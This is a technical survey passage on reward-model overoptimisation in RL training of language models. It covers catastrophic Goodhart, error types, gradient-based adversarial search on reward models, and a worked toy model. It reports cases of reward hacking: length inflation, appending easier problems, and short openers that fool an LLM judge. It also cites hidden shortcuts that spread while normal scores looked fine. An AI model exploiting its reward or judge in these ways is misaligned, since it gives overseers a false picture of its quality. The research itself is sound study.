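For example, suppose that under the initial policy the error exceeds t points with probability 1/t³. If training raises the share of outputs with errors above 1,000 points to 1%, the average proxy reward rises by about 10 points or more, with a KL divergence from the initial policy of only 0.15 nats. If training instead raises the share with errors above a million points to 0.001%, the reward rises by at least as much, with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. Higher thresholds can make the divergence as small as one likes for the same gain.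 If the probability of an error above t were e^(−t), the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the initial policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the initial policy. If the gold reward is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the initial one in the limit, because they change too few outputs to shift the average gold reward much. The researchers call this catastrophic Goodhart. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post on the same result, adds that if the gold reward is also heavy-tailed, there is no guarantee, and the average gold reward could fall without limit.

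The opposite result needs stronger assumptions. If the error and the gold reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit. This can fail without independence. In one counterexample, the gold reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exactly right about outputs more than 1 point from the average, but its errors have a variance of 4 on the ordinary outputs within 1 point of it. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of gold reward. Yet almost all of the very highest scores belong to ordinary outputs, so selecting for those scores brings the gold reward back to its average.

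Catastrophic Goodhart proves that certain policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that KL-penalised training is more likely to end with both a high reward and a large KL divergence. The problem cannot arise if the reward has an upper limit. A reward model that accepts only texts up to a certain length technically has such a limit, so in practice what matters is whether its scores look heavy-tailed over the range that a policy can reach.

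They looked for signs of this in two reward models of the time. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normal, as were a smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences. Starling's scores for random sequences were less clearly normal. The researchers also used a gradient-guided search over tokens to find high-scoring inputs. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the initial policy but gain only about 0.02 points, so the KL penalty works well for inputs this improbable.

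Light tails cannot fully explain good behaviour, though. Gao and colleagues had observed overoptimisation, which should not occur if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in real reward models depend on quality, and their counterexample shows that this dependence can cause overoptimisation even when errors are light-tailed.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) created heavy tails artificially to test their effect. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. Before training, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With a KL penalty, the gold reward first rose and then collapsed. It was much more stable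 with a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which puts more weight on outputs whose probability has grown by a large factor.

The transformation preserves the ranking of outputs, so best-of-n would choose the same ones before and after it. Policy-gradient training also depends on the sizes of the scores, so it can fail on one version of a reward model but work on another that ranks every output identically.

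The experiment does not isolate the effect of the tail's shape, because raising large scores to a high power also makes a penalty of fixed weight weaker relative to those scores. It also does not show that Rényi divergence is better than KL divergence at the same penalty strength, because for the orders tested, Rényi divergence is never smaller than KL divergence, so the same weight gives a penalty at least as strong.

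### Errors that attract a policy

Some reward errors hardly affect policy-gradient training, and some even help it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by their effect on the gold reward, using a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients.

A reward model error usually does little harm if the output's proxy reward is below the policy's current average. Such an output has a negative advantage and tends to lose probability, so it matters little whether its score is slightly or far too low, unless it is one of the best outputs.

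Errors on improbable outputs are also harmless for a time. Shang and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ only on outputs with a small enough total initial probability, training on either leads to nearly the same policy. But the limit on that probability shrinks exponentially with training time, which is the number of steps times the learning rate. With an error of 1 point and outputs whose feature vectors have a length of at most 1, the theorem guarantees that the policies differ by at most 1% up to time 1 if the initial probability is below one in 1.1 million. For the same guarantee up to time 2, it must be below one in 24 billion. This is consistent with the example above, where an exploit has almost no effect for thousands of steps and then takes over.

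A reward model can do harm by overrating an answer, even if that answer doesn't get the highest score. Suppose that the best answer earns 1 point and has a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one earns 0.8 points and has a probability of 10%, and all others earn −1. The initial push toward the mediocre answer is 89 times as strong as the push toward the best one. The policy therefore concentrates on the mediocre answer, and the best one becomes so rare that training has almost no samples of it to learn from. Shang and colleagues prove that this can delay learning the best answer for an arbitrarily long time. A bad but common answer can stall training in the same way if the reward model gives it a middling score. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a very low score can instead help the policy reach the best one sooner.

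Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar effect when trained with GRPO to follow two instructions at once. When it got half a point for each instruction and one was much easier at first, it sometimes learned only the easier one. In some of these cases, rewarding only responses that followed both instructions worked better.

This makes ordinary accuracy a poor guide to how a reward model will perform in training. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the gold standard. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the increase in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The correlation usually improved but remained weak when they stopped counting mistakes in which the rejected answers scored below the policy's average. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently improve it, so errors on such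 answers were probably not the main reason the correlation was weak.

### Failures that training finds in text

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists the exploitation of writing style, especially length, as the most common failure. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO training against a reward model lengthened Qwen3-8B's average answer on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard-Auto from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward rescaled to counteract length, the model's score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while its answers averaged 1,178 tokens, so the extra length was evidently unnecessary for better answers.

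In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), language models graded the answers and training had no effective KL penalty. On PRBench, one of the benchmarks, answers grew toward the 5,000-token limit with every grader. By the end of training, between 35% and 96% of answers were cut off at the limit; in one run on finance questions, this share had started at 9%. As the paper acknowledges, it is not possible to tell from these figures whether the added length was useful detail or padding.

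Answers can grow longer during training even when the reward is sound. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, traces one form of length growth to the way the training loss combines tokens, which can reward each extra token. Typically, the median length keeps rising, often between steps 100 and 200, while the share of correct answers stays flat. The guide attributes repetitive text to rewards for surface features, such as length and keywords, combined with a weak KL penalty. It recommends a penalty weight of at least 0.005. At 0.005, a lead of 14β is only 0.07 points, so the penalty alone would not keep a clearly overrated kind of answer from taking over.

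Training against automated judges has produced stranger results. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a model learned to attempt a maths problem and then append an unrelated problem it could solve. The reward model gave the response full marks even when the answer to the original problem was wrong. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the model's responses collapsed during training into short openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step". A 72-billion-parameter judge consistently accepted these openers with no reasoning after them.

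Most of these failures are easy to read. A language model already writes solved problems and opening phrases, and training only had to make them more common or put them in the wrong place. This fits *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez et al., 2025), which found that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours learned in pretraining. The gibberish that the Skywork reward model scored highly also came from reinforcement learning, but only after the researchers had altered the starting distribution.

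Readable failures can still go unnoticed if developers check only the usual scores. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 study of four controlled environments, found that a model's normal performance sometimes stayed the same or improved while a hidden shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove once the model had learned them.

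## Gradient ascent on the inputs of a reward model

Gradient ascent on the inputs uses the reward model's weights to change a starting input directly. It doesn't need a policy, unlike best-of-n sampling and policy gradients, which depend on what a policy produces.

### Following the slope of a picture's score

Let x be the list of a picture's pixel values, scaled from 0 to 1, and let r(x) be the score that the reward model gives the picture for some prompt. Each round computes the score, differentiates it with respect to every pixel value and takes a small step uphill:

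x ← clip( x + η ∇r(x) )

η is the step size, and "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The search repeats this update until the score is high enough or stops rising.

Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes all the slopes in one backward pass, which takes roughly twice as long as computing the score. Someone without access to the weights could estimate the same slopes by changing one pixel value at a time, but for a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels this would take 786,432 extra evaluations of the reward model at every step.

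The individual slopes can be tiny and still add up. Suppose each has a size of 0.001, so that changing one pixel value from 0 to 1 would change the score by a thousandth of a point. If the search changes every value by 1/255, the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can store, in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by about 3.1 points. If the directions were random, the gains and losses would mostly cancel, and the score would typically change by about 0.003 points.

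Clipping guarantees only that x is a valid picture. Static is also a valid picture, and no step checks whether a generator would produce x. Many researchers use this search to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network makes a mistake. They usually limit how far the picture can move from the original, so that it still looks the same to a person. This limit doesn't make the alteration natural, because faint noise also satisfies it.

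Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ran the search without a distance limit on CLIP, the network that the reward models HPS and PickScore start from. CLIP turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, and the cosine similarity of these lists measures how well the picture matches the caption. Natural pictures reach a similarity of about 0.3 with a simple caption such as "an image of a cat", while white noise reaches about 0.25. The search started from random noise and followed the gradient until the similarity was at least 0.6, twice the natural value. The results still looked like noise, both for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. Training on human preferences may change how CLIP responds to such inputs, so HPS and PickScore may not share this weakness.

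### Searching over words

A reward model for text begins by looking up each token's embedding in a table, and every calculation after that is differentiable. The gradient therefore gives the effect of moving an embedding slightly. But the moved embedding would almost never match one in the table, so the higher score would not correspond to any text.

Gradient-guided token search instead uses the gradient to predict the effect of swapping one token for another. If token a stands at some position, the predicted effect of replacing it with token b is

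predicted change = (e_b − e_a) · g

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings and g is the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at that position. A single gradient calculation is enough to predict the effect of every possible swap. For a 20-token answer and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, there are about 5.1 million of them.

These predictions are often wrong, because the formula is accurate only for small changes and the distance between two words' embeddings is not small. So the search takes a sample of the most promising swaps, runs the model on each altered text and keeps the best one. It then computes a new gradient and repeats. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) uses this kind of search to reconstruct the text that led a language model to a given output. It allows up to 700 rounds with 700 candidates each, or about 490,000 evaluations.

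The checking step is the same as in best-of-n selection, but the candidates come from the gradient's predictions rather than from a policy. The search does not take grammar into account unless researchers add a penalty for improbable text.

The resulting text can look strange. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, searched for strings that affected a language model much as a natural prompt did. For a sentence about a boy called Tom playing in the grass, the search found a string beginning "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles". In the two models whose training data they could examine, the strings relied on rarer tokens than natural prompts did. Simple classifiers could also use the model's internal activity to distinguish the two kinds of prompt with high accuracy.

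### Scoring every one-word answer

When an answer is a single token, a computer can score every possible answer, so no search is needed and the choice of optimiser cannot affect which answers score highest and lowest. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten open reward models for the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine were among the top 20 on the RewardBench leaderboard, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and six on Meta's Llama 3 family, which has about 128,000. The vocabularies include word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

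Even models from the same developer agreed only in part. One developer's Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to "love", "felicity", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own). The same developer's Llama-based model put "freedom" first and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to code fragments. Christian and colleagues see this as a sign that training for harmlessness had more influence on the Gemma-based model and training for helpfulness had more influence on the Llama-based one.

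Some of the low scores were troubling, such as the score for "homosexuals", which was among the lowest-scoring tokens in the Llama-based model. The researchers suspect that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in the rejected answers in the training data. A search for high scores would have missed this error, because it returns only what the reward model overrates. A policy trained on these scores could still learn to avoid such words.

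The researchers compared the scores with human opinion using data from EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. The data covered more than 7,000 items and 1.8 million choices. The reward models' rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with one another, where τ measures agreement between two rankings from −1 to 1. People ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank across the models was 320. "Black people" was around 200th in the human ranking and 6,591st on average in the models'. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first. Some disagreement is expected because the website's users are not a representative sample and also saw pictures of the items.

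Two other patterns look more clearly like errors. Most of the models scored common words higher than rare ones. For a question about the worst thing ever, this held in eight of the ten models even after the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was. A few answers, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", scored highly as both the best and the worst thing ever.

In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) scored the answers to 54 versions of the question and traced some of the differences between reward models to the underlying language models. For positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. Llama and Gemma showed the same difference before any preference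 training, and so did new reward models trained from the two bases on identical comparisons. A reward model's errors can therefore come from its pretraining as well as from its preference data.

### Longer answers and broken grammar

A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows 65.5 billion two-token answers, too many to score one by one. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues therefore used a gradient-guided token search on the smallest of the ten models, which is based on Gemma and has 2 billion parameters. The search only swaps tokens, so each answer is as long as the string it started from.

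Formatting made a large difference to the scores of short answers. The best single token for the "greatest thing" question scored about 4.6 points. The search found a three-token answer that scored 9.4 points, made up of a marker for bold type, the word "LIFE" in capitals and a full stop.

The longer answers were ungrammatical. For the question "What is the best thing ever?", searches from different starting points led to different answers with similar scores. One search started from a row of x's and reached 9.7 points with an answer that opened with "Ultimate answer & undervalued", put "authentic Love" in bold and ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" Another started from a sensible reply, which explained that the question was subjective. The resulting answer kept that idea but ended in "ENJOY dearly bespoke bliss", and it scored 9.3 points.

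Answers that called the question subjective scored well whether the question asked for the best or the worst thing ever, much as "depends" had among the single tokens. Emoji were common in the high-scoring answers. When the researchers searched for low scores, they found strings of code fragments that scored as low as −17.0. "Jews" appeared in low-scoring answers to both the "greatest" and the "worst" question, so the model devalued group names in longer answers as well as in one-word ones.

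Christian and colleagues think the reward model probably differs from the language model eventually tuned on it in having ungrammatical optima. They regard a reward model as a more direct record of values, because a KL penalty and refusal training constrain the tuned model. The KL penalty keeps broken text rare unless its reward is enormously higher than that of fluent text, whereas the reward model's score does not depend on how probable the text is under the initial policy. Preference data also usually compare two fluent answers, so a reward model has little chance to learn how bad broken grammar is.

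This evidence comes from a few searches on one small model, and the researchers describe the work as a proof of concept. They report scores for the optimised answers but not for well-written answers to the same questions, so the results show what kind of text the search finds but not how far the reward model overrates it.

### Do adversarial inputs lie off the manifold?

It is unclear whether the inputs found by gradient ascent are meaningless accidents, far from anything in the training data. Researchers have debated the same question about image classifiers for years.

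Part of the support for this view comes from Stutz and colleagues, who found that noise-like alterations leave the manifold. Their evidence was clearest for computer-generated letters, whose manifold they knew exactly. The nearest point on that manifold to an altered letter was almost always the original letter. Errors on the manifold were also much harder to find.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that the alterations are meaningful. In this account, a classifier learns any pattern that helps to predict the right label, including patterns that people cannot see. Some of these patterns are brittle, meaning that a tiny change to the picture can reverse what they indicate.

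They tested this with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They altered each picture slightly until a classifier assigned it to a different class, then changed its label to that class. To a person, a picture of a dog still looked like a dog but was now labelled "cat", for example. They trained a new classifier on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. When they chose the wrong classes at random, the new classifier was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

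In a harder version, all images of a class were given the same wrong label. A classifier that learned from the visible content would then label dogs as cats, for example, and do worse than guessing on ordinary pictures. The new classifier still reached 43.7% accuracy on ordinary pictures, so the invisible alterations must have contained information that also helps to classify them.

The results of Ilyas and colleagues are compatible with those of Stutz and colleagues because Ilyas and colleagues measured whether the alteration to a picture carries information, while Stutz and colleagues measured where the altered picture lies relative to natural pictures. A faint pattern typical of cats may carry real information about cats even though no natural picture combines it with a dog.

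Later work suggests there are errors of both kinds. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed adversarial examples from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). Training on Nakkiran's kind of example gave accuracies of 11.3% and 7.8%, close to guessing. Crawford and colleagues call such examples adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular trained network.

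To measure how often bugs occur, they trained four more copies of the classifier from different random starts and checked whether the altered pictures also changed the copies' predictions. The table shows the share of successful alterations that changed the copies' predictions by less than a tenth of the usual difference between two natural pictures from the classes concerned.

| Largest change to any pixel value | Share with little effect on the copies |
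|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

With tiny changes, the search mostly found bugs, but with larger ones it almost always found patterns that the other copies had also learned. The bugs were also fragile. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, the attacked classifier again correctly recognised about 86% of the deliberately constructed bugs, but only about 5% of ordinary adversarial examples.

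Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, offer an explanation of how real features can produce false results. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different features overlap. The network's reading of feature j is then

reading = a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j)

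where a_i is the strength of feature i, v_i is its direction and the sum runs over all the other features. Suppose that 500 features each overlap with feature j by 0.02. If an input activates all 500 with a strength of 0.1, they add 1.0 to the reading, as much as feature j would at full strength. Natural inputs activate few features at a time, so the interference usually stays small, but a gradient search can find combinations that natural data never contain. In small artificial networks, the alterations that a gradient search found closely matched those that the theory predicts. As the networks' features became more similarly arranged, the share of alterations that also fooled another network rose from 5% to 98%. Stevinson and colleagues regard overlap as a sufficient cause of adversarial examples but not a necessary one.

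Salvatore and colleagues emphasise how many inputs a network accepts as examples of a concept. The pictures that CLIP matched strongly with a caption varied in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, while natural pictures of one kind varied in only about 20. If a network accepts so much of the input space, any picture is close to one that it will misjudge. This account explains why gradient ascent from noise need not approach natural pictures, but it leaves open whether the search exploits real features or bugs.

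"Off the manifold" can also refer to the network's internal representation. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports that adversarial changes to pictures push CLIP's embeddings in directions that the embeddings of unaltered pictures rarely use. This shift might help detect adversarial inputs, but it does not prove that the features involved are meaningless.

### Shared features and private bugs in reward models

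An error found with input gradients may be a bug limited to one network or a real feature that the reward model overrates, and this affects whether the error matters to someone who uses a different search. A bug limited to one network is unlikely to appear in a policy's samples, and another reward model would probably score the same output differently. An overrated feature is more serious because the policy may already produce it in a milder form, which policy-gradient training can amplify.

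The long answers that Christian and colleagues found are ungrammatical, but they contain warmth, emphasis and cautious remarks about subjectivity, which also occur in good answers. They look more like exaggerations of these features than arbitrary errors. If the reward model also overrates these features in fluent text, the gradient search has revealed an on-manifold bias through an off-manifold answer. By contrast, a person looking at the noise that scored highly with CLIP cannot tell what the network responded to.

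Zhang and colleagues found that random tokens scored poorly in their tests, so a search has to find particular combinations. Crawford and colleagues' results suggest that when large changes are possible, these combinations mostly use features that similar networks share. Gradient ascent on a reward model often doesn't limit the size of the change, so other reward models trained in a similar way might make many of the same errors. However, this extrapolates from small pictures and classifiers, and it may not hold for text.

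In the follow-up by Christian, Thompson and colleagues, reward models built on the same language model inherited similar preferences, which makes shared errors more plausible. If three such models all give an answer a high score, this may reflect their common origin rather than the answer's quality.

An experiment like that of Ilyas and colleagues could test this directly. Researchers could take ordinary comparisons and slightly alter each rejected answer until a reward model scored it above the preferred one. They would then train a new reward model on these pairs, with the altered answers labelled as preferred. If the new model learned only from the visible content, it would rank ordinary pairs the wrong way round. Better-than-chance accuracy on ordinary pairs would show that the alterations contained real information about preferences. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the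 visible content might have outweighed the alterations.

The inputs that gradient ascent finds also depend on the network that supplies the gradient. Salvatore and colleagues repeated their search from noise on 18 classifiers that differed in how well they resisted adversarial examples. For most of the classifiers, the results looked like noise. The most robust ones produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer for a few classes, although nothing in the search required a natural picture. A reward model with similar robustness might lead the search to outputs that people can recognise. That would make its errors easier to inspect but would not guarantee that the highest-scoring outputs were good.

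## Why sampling stays near the policy and input gradients leave it: a worked model

Best-of-n sampling and policy gradients mostly find failures that a person can read or recognise, while gradient ascent on the inputs often ends in noise or broken grammar. A toy model in which every output is two numbers, u and v, shows the same difference and can be solved exactly.

### One reward model, two directions

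The policy draws u from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It draws v independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. The data direction u stands for something that varies widely among ordinary outputs, such as how detailed a picture is. The off-data direction v stands for something that hardly varies, such as the strength of a faint pixel pattern. The two rewards are

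proxy reward = u + v

gold reward = u − 10v²

The reward model scores u correctly, but it also rewards v, and a large v in either direction ruins the output. This error is hard to detect on the policy's own outputs, because v typically changes the score by 0.01 and u by 1. The proxy and gold rewards rank about 99.7% of pairs in the same order, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the error.

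A slope in v is plausible because data that never vary in some direction do not train a network to be flat in that direction. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies networks trained on data in a linear subspace. Training never changes the part of the first-layer weights perpendicular to the subspace, so that part's random initial values give the network a slope in those directions. If half of the network's units are active and 90% of the input directions lie outside the subspace, the paper's theorem shows that this slope is at least 0.47 with high probability. Smaller initial weights or regularisation can reduce it. Reward models have many layers and start from pretrained networks, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

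Best-of-1,000 picks the output with the highest u + v. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and nearly all of the variation in the score comes from u. The selected outputs therefore average 3.24 in u and only 0.0003 in v, and their gold reward averages 3.24.

Gradient ascent starts from the policy's mean, where u and v are both 0. The proxy reward has a slope of 1 in each direction, so the search raises u and v equally. Over the same distance of 3.24, each rises to 2.29. The proxy reward reaches 4.58, higher than with best-of-1,000, but the gold reward falls to 2.29 − 10 × 2.29², or about −50.

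A v of 2.29 is 229 standard deviations from the policy's mean, so the policy would produce a value that high about once in 10¹¹⁴⁰⁰ draws. Stopping the ascent early would avoid the damage but gain almost nothing, because the gold reward peaks at 0.025, when u and v have each risen by 0.05, and is back to zero when they have each risen by 0.1.

### A hundred off-data directions

There are many directions in which natural pictures hardly vary. Suppose there are 100 of these off-data directions, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. The proxy reward is u plus the sum of the values along all 100 directions, and the gold reward is u minus 10 times the sum of their squares. The table compares best-of-1,000 with two runs of gradient ascent, one that covers a distance of 3.24 and one that stops at the same proxy reward as best-of-1,000.

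| Off-data directions | Search | Change in u | Change in each v | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-1,000 | 3.24 | 0.0003 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 1 | Gradient, same distance | 2.29 | 2.29 | 4.58 | −50 |
| 1 | Gradient, same proxy reward | 1.62 | 1.62 | 3.24 | −25 |
| 100 | Best-of-1,000 | 3.23 | 0.0003 | 3.26 | 3.13 |
| 100 | Gradient, distance 3.24 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 32.6 | −104 |
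| 100 | Gradient, same proxy reward | 0.03 | 0.03 | 3.26 | −1.0 |

The extra directions make little difference to best-of-1,000, but gradient ascent now gets 99% of its proxy reward from off-data directions and hardly improves u. Over the same distance, it reaches ten times the proxy reward of best-of-1,000.

For the same reward model, how bad gradient ascent looks depends on whether it is compared with best-of-1,000 at equal distance or at equal proxy reward. With 100 off-data directions, gradient ascent matches the proxy reward of best-of-1,000 after moving a tenth of the distance. Its gold reward at that point is −1.0, compared with −104 at equal distance. Both are much worse than the 3.13 from best-of-1,000.

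### The covariance rule

Selection depends only on the total score, so it cannot favour u or v separately. A high score is evidence that both u and v are high, in proportion to how much each contributes to the score's variance. In the two-number model, u contributes 1 to that variance and v contributes 0.0001, so u accounts for 10,000 times as much of the winner's lead.

In general, let g be the slope of the proxy reward and Σ the covariance matrix of the policy's outputs, which records how much each direction varies and which directions vary together. With a normally distributed policy and a linear proxy reward, the average output moves as follows:

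- best-of-n: m Σg / √(gᵀΣg), where m is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws (3.24 for n = 1,000)
- the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β: Σg / β
- gradient ascent on the inputs: a multiple of g

If the directions vary independently, as u and v do, Σg is each direction's variance times its slope. The second line comes from multiplying the initial policy's probabilities by e^(r/β). For a linear reward, this shifts a normal distribution without changing its width.

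Best-of-n and the KL-penalised policy therefore move in the same direction, though they are different policies. With β at about 0.31, the KL-penalised policy has the same average u as best-of-1,000, 3.24. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is 5.25 nats, against 5.91 for best-of-1,000. An identity in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) implies that the difference of 0.66 nats is exactly the KL divergence of the best-of-1,000 policy from the KL-penalised one. This extra divergence arises because selection makes the scores more alike. Their standard deviation is about 0.35 under best-of-1,000, whereas the KL-penalised policy keeps the original value of 1.

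The rule for a small step has a simple explanation. If the policy's mean moves by a in u and b in v, the KL divergence is

½ ( a² + 10,000 b² )

A step of 0.01 in v therefore produces the same KL divergence as a step of 1 in u. The step that raises the proxy reward most for a fixed KL divergence moves 10,000 times as far in u as in v. The input gradient instead gives the step that raises the proxy reward most for a fixed squared distance, a² + b².

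Some reinforcement-learning methods build the KL measure into every update. For example, the update in *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) multiplies each sample's deviation from the mean by that sample's reward, then adds the sum of these products to the mean. On average, this sum is a multiple of Σg.

Evolutionary biologists use the same rule to describe how selection changes a population's average traits. In this "Lande equation", the change per generation is the genetic covariance matrix times the slope of fitness (Watanabe, 2023, *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*). *A Multivariate Analysis of Genetic Constraints to Life History Evolution*, a study of wild red deer, explains that the covariance deflects the response away from the direction in which fitness rises fastest.

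Selection would still keep v small even if the proxy reward had a much steeper slope in v. If the proxy reward were u + 100v, v would contribute as much to the variance of the score as u. Best-of-1,000 would then raise u by 2.29 and v by 0.023, with a gold reward of about 2.28. Gradient ascent over a distance of 3.24 would move almost entirely along v and reach a gold reward of −105.

There is also a limit that holds for any reward model. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, uses it to explain how fast reward can grow with KL divergence, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a short proof for normally distributed rewards. The same argument works for v. Let σ be the standard deviation of a normally distributed quantity under the initial policy. A standard inequality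 for KL divergence says that for any positive number t,

t × (change in the average) ≤ KL + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing the t that gives the tightest limit yields

change in the average ≤ σ √(2 KL)

For v, σ is 0.01. No policy within 5.9 nats, the KL divergence of best-of-1,000, can raise the average v by more than 0.034, even if the reward model scores only v. A shift of that size lowers gold reward by only about 0.01 points. Mroueh's version of the bound also covers other distributions whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. It fails for heavy-tailed quantities, which is why catastrophic Goodhart can occur at a small KL divergence.

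Gradient ascent has no such limit, so its safety in this model depends on the slope in v. If that slope were 0.01 instead of 1, ascent over a distance of 3.24 would end at a gold reward of 3.23, almost the same as selection. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) reports that the input gradients of image classifiers align with the data manifold early in training, then become less aligned as the network fits its labels more closely. Training on adversarial examples avoided this decline. If reward models behave the same way, the late stages of training on human comparisons could make them more vulnerable to gradient search.

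### Policy gradients: the same direction on average

Plain policy-gradient training does not follow the covariance rule, even though it learns only from samples. Suppose training can change the policy's mean but not its spread. The average proxy reward is then the mean of u plus the mean of v, so its gradient with respect to each mean is 1.

The score-function estimator arrives at this gradient from samples alone. For v, it averages

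(u + v) × v / 0.01²

when the policy's mean is 0. The average of (u + v) × v is the covariance between the score and v, which is 0.0001. Dividing by the variance of v, also 0.0001, gives 1. The division undoes exactly the factor that protects v under selection. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the general form, in which the gradient is the covariance between the reward and the derivative of the log-probability.

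A pathwise gradient gives the same answer more directly. It is the derivative of the proxy reward with respect to the mean, where v is the mean plus 0.01 times a random number that is held fixed. In this linear model, the derivative is exactly 1 for every sample.

The two estimators have the same mean but differ greatly in how many samples they need. A single-sample score-function estimate has a variance of about 2 for u and 10,000 for v, so a standard error of 0.1 takes about 200 samples for u and a million for v, 5,000 times as many. If the policy's standard deviation in v were ten times smaller, the number of samples needed for v would be 100 times higher. If the policy never varied in v, the samples would contain no information about the slope in v, but the pathwise gradient would still be 1.

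With a batch of 512 samples, the estimate for v has a standard error of 4.4 around a true slope of 1, so it has the right sign only 59% of the time. But over many batches the errors partly cancel, while the effect of the slope accumulates. Suppose each update moves the mean by 0.002 times the estimated gradient, with the average reward as the baseline. After about 1,150 updates, or 590,000 samples, u has risen by about 2.3 and so has v, give or take 0.3. The gold reward is then about −50, as with gradient ascent. Because of the noise, the off-data direction takes many samples to find, but a long training run still moves along it.

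Even a weak KL penalty would have stopped the policy much earlier, since the final policy in this example is about 26,000 nats from the initial one. With β at 0.31, the pull back towards the initial policy balances the slope once v has risen by 0.0003, while u can rise by 3.24. Whether policy-gradient training follows the covariance rule therefore depends on what limits its KL divergence.

According to *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015), the variance of the score-function estimator, which estimates gradients from samples, often grows in proportion to the number of sampled variables. Pathwise gradients usually have lower variance, but it becomes high when the function is rough. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* likewise finds no ranking of the estimators that holds for every function.

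### Precise steps on the wrong reward

A low-variance gradient estimate helps only if the gradient is worth following. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with four two-dimensional Gaussian policies on a standard test function with several peaks. One policy used the score-function estimator. The other three used pathwise gradients through different functions: the true function, a small network fitted to 1,024 points of it, and the same kind of network fitted to 32 points. Each update used five samples.

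The score-function policy moved erratically and could fail to improve. All three pathwise policies moved smoothly, including the one with the inaccurate network. The researchers conclude that pathwise gradients need either the true function or a strong approximation, because otherwise they can converge to a poor solution. The network fitted to 32 points represents a bad reward model here, and a smooth training curve does not show that the reward model is right.

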